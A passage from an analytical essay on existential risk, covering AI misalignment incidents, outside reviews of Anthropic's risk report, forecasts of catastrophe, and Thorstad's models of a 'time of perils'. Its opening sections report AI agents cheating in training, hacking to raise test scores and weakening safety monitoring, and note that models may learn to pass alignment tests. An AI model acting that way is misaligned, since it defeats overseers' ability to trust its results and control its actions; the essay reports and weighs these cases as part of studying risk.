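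Critics say that such experiments push models into behaving badly. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. He cites an experiment in real training environments where a model learned to cheat despite instructions not to, then became destructive in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling the model it was allowed to cheat.

Amodei also rejects the view that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. He argues only that models develop many strange behaviors, some of which persist and some of which are destructive, so a powerful model could be very dangerous even if it had picked up the behavior from science fiction in its training data. This largely avoids Thorstad's demand for proof that a wide range of agents would pursue catastrophic power, since one widely copied model might be enough. But it is no reason to think that catastrophe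 is likely.

### Incidents and outside reviews

The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits the argument that AI systems will acquire access and resources to achieve other goals, but the agents were trying to raise a test score, not take control of the world. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents. Later that month, it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

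Other companies have had problems too, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) addressed patterns across the industry. Painter is president of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote to Congress that hacking by Claude was "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from the letter. Both explanations could be partly right, since a badly configured test may give an agent an opportunity that a well-aligned agent would not take.

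In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines the report. According to Constantin, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed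 publication, but METR published the review without redactions.

The limits of AI models protect people only until the models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do, but thought it probably could not reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR had seen much more of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If AI did most AI research, new models might gain dangerous abilities faster than people could test for them.

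Nobody can yet measure this danger reliably. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled method for telling whether a more powerful system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to pass them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most models of late 2025 pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. The incidents show that misaligned behavior happens outside artificial experiments, but they cannot show whether far more capable systems would have goals bad enough to lead them to disempower humanity, which is the question Thorstad raises.

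### When people use AI to take power or gradually lose it

AI could also cause an existential catastrophe while doing exactly what its owners asked. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei fears that autonomous weapons, surveillance of every conversation and personalized propaganda would remove this check on their power. If AI also gave one government overwhelming military superiority, no foreign power could overthrow that government. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. Amodei heads an American AI company, so he has a commercial interest in putting China first, although he includes his own industry on the list.

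A seizure of power would probably disempower most people permanently rather than cause extinction, because the rulers would be human and want to survive. Extinction would require a further event, such as a war fought with engineered pathogens or the rulers losing control of their AI.

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have reason to consider what people want. If AI did nearly all the work and the fighting, that reason would weaken. Each step might seem sensible at the time, since a company that kept slower human managers could lose to one that replaced them. Some oil-rich states are partly similar, because oil revenue makes their rulers less dependent on taxpayers. But Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, and retired people in many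 countries have considerable political influence although they no longer work.

If people gradually lost influence to AI and could not regain it, the most direct result would be permanent disempowerment. Extinction could follow if an automated economy took over the land and energy that people need and they no longer had the power to stop it. There is little direct evidence about this route, because no society has yet been able to do without its people's work.

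## How large the risk is and how it is estimated

Researchers cannot estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires, because it has never happened. The time humans have already survived puts a fairly firm upper limit on the risk from natural causes. The risk from technology is much harder to estimate, and researchers have had to rely on people's judgment, on occasions when nuclear war came close, and on the apparent absence of other civilizations.

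### The natural baseline

One way to estimate natural risk is to list every natural hazard, estimate the chance that each would kill everyone, and add up the results. But the list might omit hazards nobody has discovered. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids this problem by using only the age of our species. If humans have lasted a long time, the yearly risk from all natural causes together, known or unknown, was probably low.

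If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt).

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider it almost certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year and likely that it is below 1 in 87,000, which is about 0.1% a century.

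These figures give the chance of surviving at a given level of risk, which is different from the chance that the risk is at that level. Someone with strong independent evidence for a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year could accept that humanity had been somewhat lucky. But longer records suggest that the risk is even lower. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which at the same 10% standard gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. This record is less relevant because several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived. Still, the typical human-like species seems to have lasted nearly a million years, which also implies a very low yearly risk.

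The known hazards fit these limits. Asteroids at least 5 kilometers wide hit the Earth about once in six million years. Those about 1 kilometer wide hit about once in 500,000 years, but would probably not kill everyone. Geologists used to think that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers happened about once in 1.1 million years, but a newer estimate is once in 17,000 years. If that is right, humans have lived through about a dozen. The worst eruption of the past two million years took place in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Much larger outpourings of lava, which geologists have linked to mass extinctions, happen only once in 20 to 30 million years.

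### Whether survival biases the record

A species can study its own history only if it has survived. If every intelligent species needed 200,000 years to develop science, its scientists would always find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous their world had been. Humanity's long survival would then be no evidence that its risk of extinction had been low.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that a high risk would normally leave survivors with a short history. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year, and science depends on a chance event that takes a million years on average. Almost every species would die out before that event. The few that developed science would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find only a short past. In models of this kind, correcting for the bias weakens the limits by less than a factor of two. The limit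 of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000.

The correction would have to be much larger if science could not have arisen early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. This shows that the timing varied, but not that science could have arisen within the first few thousand years. Extinction rates among other mammals provide a better check, because scientists could have observed a high rate among them even though humans survived. The highest extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species is about 1 in 560,000 a year.

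### Why the limit does not cover new technology

All these calculations assume that the risk is no higher now than it was for our ancestors. That is reasonable for asteroids, but nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. By the 10% standard, surviving for 81 years rules out only yearly risks above 2.8%, and a yearly risk of 2.8% would give a 94% chance of extinction within a century. If the risk were one in six per century, as Ord estimated, humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving those 81 years. Advanced AI and engineered pathogens have even shorter histories.

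Modern conditions can make natural dangers worse, for example when a new disease spreads by air travel, but the long record still provides a baseline for judging the risk. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of a natural disease ending humanity above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern life has made this danger at least 14 times greater than the highest natural risk the record allows.

### Ord's estimates

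In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The figures date from 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic ended and before AI companies released the first widely used language models.

| Danger | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
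| Other dangers from human activity, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All dangers together** | **1 in 6** |

If the dangers were independent, their combined risk would be about 18%, close to Ord's total. Nearly all of that risk comes from dangers with little or no track record. Unforeseen dangers alone contribute more than 30 times as much as nuclear war. The table also combines very different kinds of evidence. The fossil record supports the figure for natural events, while the figure for AI is Ord's own judgment.

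Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so his estimate for AI ranges from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* found even this range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject. The essay also noted that Ord did not specify which disasters the AI figure includes. It might cover only an AI system seizing control, or it might also cover a gradual loss of human influence and people using AI to take power.

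Ranking dangers creates a further problem, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Suppose that ten dangers each carry a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and that each estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 98% chance that at least one estimate is ten times too high, in which case an overestimated danger will top the list. The highest estimates are therefore the most likely to be too high, especially where evidence is thin. This is a reason to lower Ord's figure for AI somewhat, though it does not show that he overestimated the risk, because some dangers really are greater than others.

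In his February 2024 talk, Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and that from nuclear war had risen. He saw no clear trend in the risk from pandemics. Scientists had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but governments had spent disappointingly little on defenses against the next pandemic. For AI, he welcomed the new interest from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He gave no new numbers, because his old estimates were heavily rounded and none had changed much. He also took some comfort in language models not being inherently agents that pursue goals. Companies now routinely run them as agents, so this is less reassuring than it was.

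### A tournament for forecasters

Ord's figures are one person's opinion. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected opinions from a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Williams, who helped write up the results, the group included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages of forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, the organizers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise its own forecasts again.

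The organizers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. They could not do this for 2100, so they asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded the most accurate predictions. Participants also had an incentive to write persuasive explanations.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the discussion beneath it, and Hadshar, who reported the AI results with the institute.

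| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters nearly agreed with Ord about the risk from nuclear war, which he put at 0.1%. But his figure for AI was 26 times theirs, and for engineered pandemics more than 300 times theirs. This is partly because Ord's figures include existential catastrophes that leave people alive. That seems unlikely to explain a 300-fold difference, because it isn't obvious how an engineered pandemic could leave many people alive and still ruin humanity's future forever.

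The experts may have been more worried partly because of who chose to take part. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These figures do not show that the experts' forecasts were wrong, because some experts will have joined the movement after studying the dangers and finding them serious.

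The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put extinction risk about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute expected a much smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

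*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. This would be strange if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely about distant dates because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

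Some participants blamed the disagreement on the format, which required them to argue through written comments in large teams of mostly anonymous people. Replies could take more than a week, and one participant said that by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. A smaller follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the format was not the only cause. It brought together 22 people from opposite sides to work on the question of AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

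Neither the superforecasters nor the experts were much better at predicting the near future, so their records give us little reason to trust one group more about 2100. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. For example, they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

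Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither was more accurate than simply assuming that current trends would continue. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

The superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed when asked to assume faster AI progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AI that could do all human work cheaply arrived by 2070. The experts' median estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' rose from about 0.2% to 1%, which was still below the experts' original estimate. The two groups disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do, and less about when it will arrive.

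### What newer surveys add

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about AI in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity, if it is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. Forecasters on both sides thought faster progress was more dangerous because it left society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

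AI researchers give similar figures for a different outcome. In 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large figures. When the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question, the mean was 50.5%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most, so the higher figure mainly shows how much survey results depend on who answers.

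*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% figure adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, which includes many published estimates of the risk.

Other recent surveys asked about smaller disasters or about policy. In a 2026 survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed 10 million people or more. Such a disaster could kill as few as one person in 800. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. We cannot infer a probability from this,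 since someone who put the risk at only 1% could reasonably want to slow down.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should disregard all forecasts of the probability of existential risk from AI. The essay accepts that evidence about existential risks may come too late, but notes that governments must set priorities and do not prepare for an alien invasion. The contrast with asteroids supports its case, because astronomers can count craters, track orbits and calculate the energy of an impact, while no one has comparable data or an accepted theory for AI.

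This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 3% and 6%. But a government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide how much to spend on safety, and if it spends almost nothing, it is acting as though the risk were very small. The forecasts at least show that a large share of the people who have studied the question don't believe the risk is that small.

### Near misses since 1945

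The world has come close to nuclear war several times. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain wanted to fire it until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though historians dispute how close the captain came to firing. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training program appeared on the live screens of America's air defense command. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a false alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar operators feared that a Norwegian research rocket was a missile, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase.

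These cases show that leaders and machines make mistakes that could start a war nobody wants, but not how likely such a war was. Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, and in 1979 officers soon found that other sensors had detected nothing. People can interpret the same incident as a near failure of the system or as evidence that one of its several safeguards worked.

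The absence of nuclear war so far is compatible with very different levels of danger. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses. If each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be about 90%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be about 11%. At 50% each, it would be about one in a thousand, so only chances much higher than 20% are hard to believe. The number of near misses is also uncertain, because many incidents may remain secret and people disagree about which ones were serious.

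Survivorship bias affects estimates of nuclear war risk less than estimates of extinction risk, because a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors who would know it had happened. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore evidence that the yearly chance is not very high.

Estimating extinction risk from near misses also requires the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war in 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. But 1962 was exceptionally dangerous, and the same risk spread over the 81 years since 1945 averages about 1 in 240,000 a year, below their less cautious limit of 1 in 87,000. The one in a thousand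 is also only an assumption. Nobody has found a way for a war with today's arsenals to kill everyone, so near misses are weak evidence that extinction is likely, even though they are strong evidence that a terrible war is possible.

### The silence of other civilizations

If technology usually destroys the species that develop it, this might explain why astronomers have found no sign of anyone else. In 1961, the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect:

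N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each such star. The next three terms are the fraction of those planets where life begins, the fraction of living worlds where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that send signals. L is the number of years those species keep signaling. If a new civilization starts signaling every ten years, there are about 30 at any time if each lasts 300 years, and 100,000 if each lasts a million years.

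The term in the Drake equation that bears on the time of perils is L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable. It is perhaps the term scientists know least about. In *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck*, Shostak (2009) recalls Sagan's remark that people had to estimate it "from no examples at all". Published values differ by a factor of 100,000. Humans invented nuclear weapons and radio astronomy at nearly the same time, so if other species do the same, many might destroy themselves within a few centuries of becoming detectable. But this inference rests on the single case of humanity, which has not destroyed itself.

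In the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson generalized this idea. Lifeless matter must pass through a series of steps to become a civilization that spreads visibly across the stars, including the origin of life, complex cells, intelligence and the settlement of space. Since nobody seems to have completed the series, at least one step must be extremely hard. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. If it lies in our past, for example because life hardly ever begins, we have already been lucky, but if it lies ahead, almost every civilization at our stage fails. Signs of life that began independently on Mars would be bad news, because they would suggest the origin of life is not the obstacle.

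Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that the lack of any sign of other civilizations is not very surprising. People who use Drake's equation usually put in a single best guess for each term, and they often get a galaxy full of civilizations. But scientists' estimates of how often life begins are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Suppose it is equally likely that civilizations arise around one star in a million or around one star in 100 billion billion. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so the average number of civilizations is at least 50,000, yet there is a 50% chance that the galaxy contains nobody but us. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the best guesses with realistic ranges, they found a substantial chance that humanity is alone.

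This greatly weakens the inference from a silent galaxy to widespread self-destruction. Suppose we start out 10% confident that practically all technological civilizations destroy themselves. If we know that life begins easily, and self-destruction is the only possible explanation for the silence, we should become certain that they do. But if there is a 50% chance that life is so rare that the galaxy would be silent anyway, our confidence should rise only to about 18%. If that chance is 90%, our confidence should rise to just 11%.

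The silence also gives us no reason to prefer one moderate estimate of risk over another. If 100,000 civilizations each faced Ord's one-in-six risk, about 83,000 would survive and the galaxy would not be empty. Only a danger that destroys nearly every civilization could explain the silence. AI is a doubtful candidate because a system that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space, although the astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed it.

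### Whether the risk has to be high

The superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100 and Ord's 17% for existential catastrophe over a century are both defensible, and the evidence described here can't settle which is closer to the truth. Someone would have to be very confident that neither AI nor engineered pathogens could end humanity to put the total risk below 0.1%, and many specialists think they could. Putting it above 50% would take equal confidence that people will fail to prevent a disaster whose mechanism is still in dispute.

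Even the low end is far above the natural baseline. A 1% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 is about 1 in 7,800 a year, which is 11 times the limit of 1 in 87,000 and more than 100 times the limit of 1 in 870,000. The present would therefore still be unusually dangerous if Ord's one in six were too high, as long as new technology has added something like one percentage point to a natural risk that was probably well below 0.1% a century.

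The evidence that the present is far more dangerous than the average century is much stronger than the evidence that it is the most dangerous period in human history. The fossil record puts an upper limit on the average risk of extinction over 200,000 years, but not on the risk in each century. A single century with a 5% chance of extinction, perhaps when humans were few and a drought or an eruption struck, would have raised that average by only 1 in 4 million a year, too little to affect the calculation.

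The exact number still matters when people have to give something up to reduce the risk. Clancy asked whether it is good to speed up science, given that it cures diseases and raises incomes but may also help someone engineer a pandemic. He estimated that the yearly extinction risk from such pandemics was 140 times as high on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the dangers of speeding up science outweigh the benefits on the experts' figures if humanity's future is worth more than about 100 years of the world's present well-being. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' figures, on which the future would have to be worth vastly more than that.

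## Whether the danger is temporary, and why that matters

Humanity could survive one very dangerous century, or several, but not an endless series of them. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 1 in 83 million chance of lasting a hundred. If the risk instead halved every century, to one in twelve, then one in twenty-four, humanity would have about a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely. Nearly all the danger would come in the first three centuries, which humanity would have about a 73% chance of surviving.

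Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the hazard rates in successive centuries. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

As long as no single rate reaches 100%, this product is greater than zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. In the halving example the sum is one third. But the sum can be infinite even if the risk keeps falling towards zero. If the risk fell from 1/6 to 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on, the sum would grow without limit and humanity would eventually die out, though it would have about a 41% chance of lasting a hundred centuries and a 6% chance of lasting a billion years. If each century's risk were instead 1/6 divided by the square of the century's number, giving 1/6, 1/24, 1/54, 1/96 and so on, the sum would be finite and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 75%.

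Any constant risk after the time of perils, however low, also makes the sum infinite. At 0.01% per century, humanity would last about a million years on average. An even chance of lasting a billion years would require a risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. That is less than a thousandth of the upper limit on natural risk inferred from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*.

### The value of making one century safer

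It seems obvious that the more danger humanity is in, the more it matters to reduce the danger. Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model that Ord devised. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the hazard rate is a constant r per century, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. If a century counts only when humanity survives to the end of it, the expected value of the world, V[W], is

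V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a hazard rate of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action X cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r, so the value of the action is

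V[X] = fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the hazard rate, r. If r is 20%, a 10% cut raises the chance of surviving this century by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v. If r is 2%, the same cut raises that chance by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v. The cut is worth 0.1v in both cases. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of a single century.

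Removing one percentage point of risk is worth less when the risk is high, which makes matters worse for the pessimist, although the point might be easier to remove. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. Supposing that people today could reduce the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much either. If the risk starts at 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth about 0.56v, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

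Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are worth more than this one. If the present century is worth v and the nth century is worth n² times as much, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a hazard rate of 20%, but 49,950v at 0.2%. With n³, which might describe a civilization spreading through space in all directions, the value of the cut at a 20% hazard rate rises to 60.5v. High risk still keeps the value fairly low, because humanity is unlikely to reach the centuries in which growth would matter most.

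This conclusion depends on growth being gradual. If every century after this one were 1,000 times as valuable as the present, the 10% cut would be worth about 80v even at a constant risk of 20%. Someone who expects new technology to transform human life within a century or two can therefore dispute the simple model's conclusion without assuming that the danger will end.

### What changes if the danger ends

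Thorstad considers the time of perils the best way to combine a high present risk with a very high value for reducing it. In his model, the hazard rate is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a post-peril risk of r_l forever. The value of a future that begins after the danger has ended is

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

An action that cuts this century's risk by the fraction f is now worth

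V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE.

The first part covers the dangerous period and cannot exceed v. The second part, r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE, covers everything afterwards. Here rf is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and V_SAFE is what humanity gains if it survives them.

With a hazard rate of 20%, a 10% cut and a dangerous period of two centuries, the extra chance of reaching safety is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 1.6%. If the post-peril risk is 0.1%, V_SAFE is 999v and the action is worth about 16v. If the risk is 0.01%, those values rise to 9,999v and about 160v. A sentence in the paper's draft gives 160v for a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table both give 16v. The table shows how quickly the action's value shrinks as the dangerous period gets longer.

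| Length of dangerous period | Post-peril risk of 1% | Post-peril risk of 0.1% | Post-peril risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to make large sacrifices to survive until Monday. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

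The model also shows that his claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk does not always hold. The value of a proportional cut in risk is roughly proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is largest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, a higher hazard rate therefore makes the cut more valuable until the rate reaches 50%. With a post-peril risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth 160v at a hazard rate of 20% but only about 20v at 2%. Greater danger therefore deserves more attention, as people ordinarily assume, if it will soon pass but not if it will last for dozens of centuries.

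### A small chance of lasting safety

The possibility that the danger will end can dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it very unlikely. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and gives a 1% chance to it staying there for two centuries and then falling to 0.01%. The 1% chance contributes 1.6v to the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, while the other 99% contributes about 0.1v. If the risk instead fell to one in a million per century, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of that happening would contribute more than everything else.

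Uncertainty about the post-peril risk has a similar effect. If that risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the average value of V_SAFE is about 3,700v. Averaging the three risks first, to get 0.37%, would give only 270v. The lowest rate that a person takes seriously contributes most to the average value, because it produces by far the longest future.

However, uncertainty about a constant risk does not have this effect. If r might be either 20% or 0.1% forever, humanity has a much better chance of a long future than if r were certainly 20%. But a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth 0.1v, because its value is the same at either rate. A long future is likely only at the lower rate, where there is little risk to remove. Reducing risk now becomes far more valuable only if risk is high now and falls to a low level later.

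Thorstad accepts that a small probability of a short dangerous period can produce an enormous expected value, but he gives several reasons to resist the conclusion. One is that a small probability still lowers the expected value. Someone who thought that preventing extinction was 10¹⁵ times better than the best alternative, and who gave the time of perils a probability of 1 in 100,000, should reduce that advantage to 10¹⁰. Doubts about whether the future will be good, or about the moral theory behind the calculation, would reduce it further, and together they might eliminate it.

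He also points out that the danger might return, since people will probably invent more dangerous technologies. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries but jumps back to 20% in one century out of every hundred. The value of a 10% cut in today's risk then falls from 160v to about 8v. Brief relapses reduce the value nearly as much as a permanently higher risk would, so a value of 160v requires safety that almost never fails.

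Thorstad thinks that without a supporting argument the time of perils hypothesis deserves very little credence, perhaps less than one in a million. Under the hypothesis, existential risk was low, has risen sharply, and will soon become almost negligible and stay that way, and most quantities do not behave like this. But anyone who accepts that the risk is now high has already accepted a sharp break with the past, and it would also be surprising if the risk stayed at 20% for thousands of years. Many dangers to individuals, such as an operation or an infection, do pass. One in a million therefore seems much too low for the claim that the risk will fall at some point. It is easier to defend for the claim that the risk will fall two-thousandfold within two centuries and never rise again, though even that estimate is very confident given how little evidence people have.

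### Cumulative risk and background risk

Many estimates of the value of preventing extinction rest on the unstated assumption that humanity would then remain safe. In 2013, Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ more lives. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

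In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that this figure refers to cumulative risk, meaning the chance of a catastrophe at any time in those billion years. People today can mainly affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few. If the hazard rate is constant, it must be below about 1 in 540,000 per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. Starting from 20%, people would have to cut the risk in every century by a factor of about 100,000 to achieve this seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk.

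This objection depends on the danger continuing. If two centuries at 20% risk each were followed by almost perfect safety, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would raise the chance of surviving the full billion years by nearly as much, and Bostrom's figure would be roughly right. Thorstad largely sets the time of perils aside in that paper, so it shows how much Bostrom's calculation relies on the hypothesis, but doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

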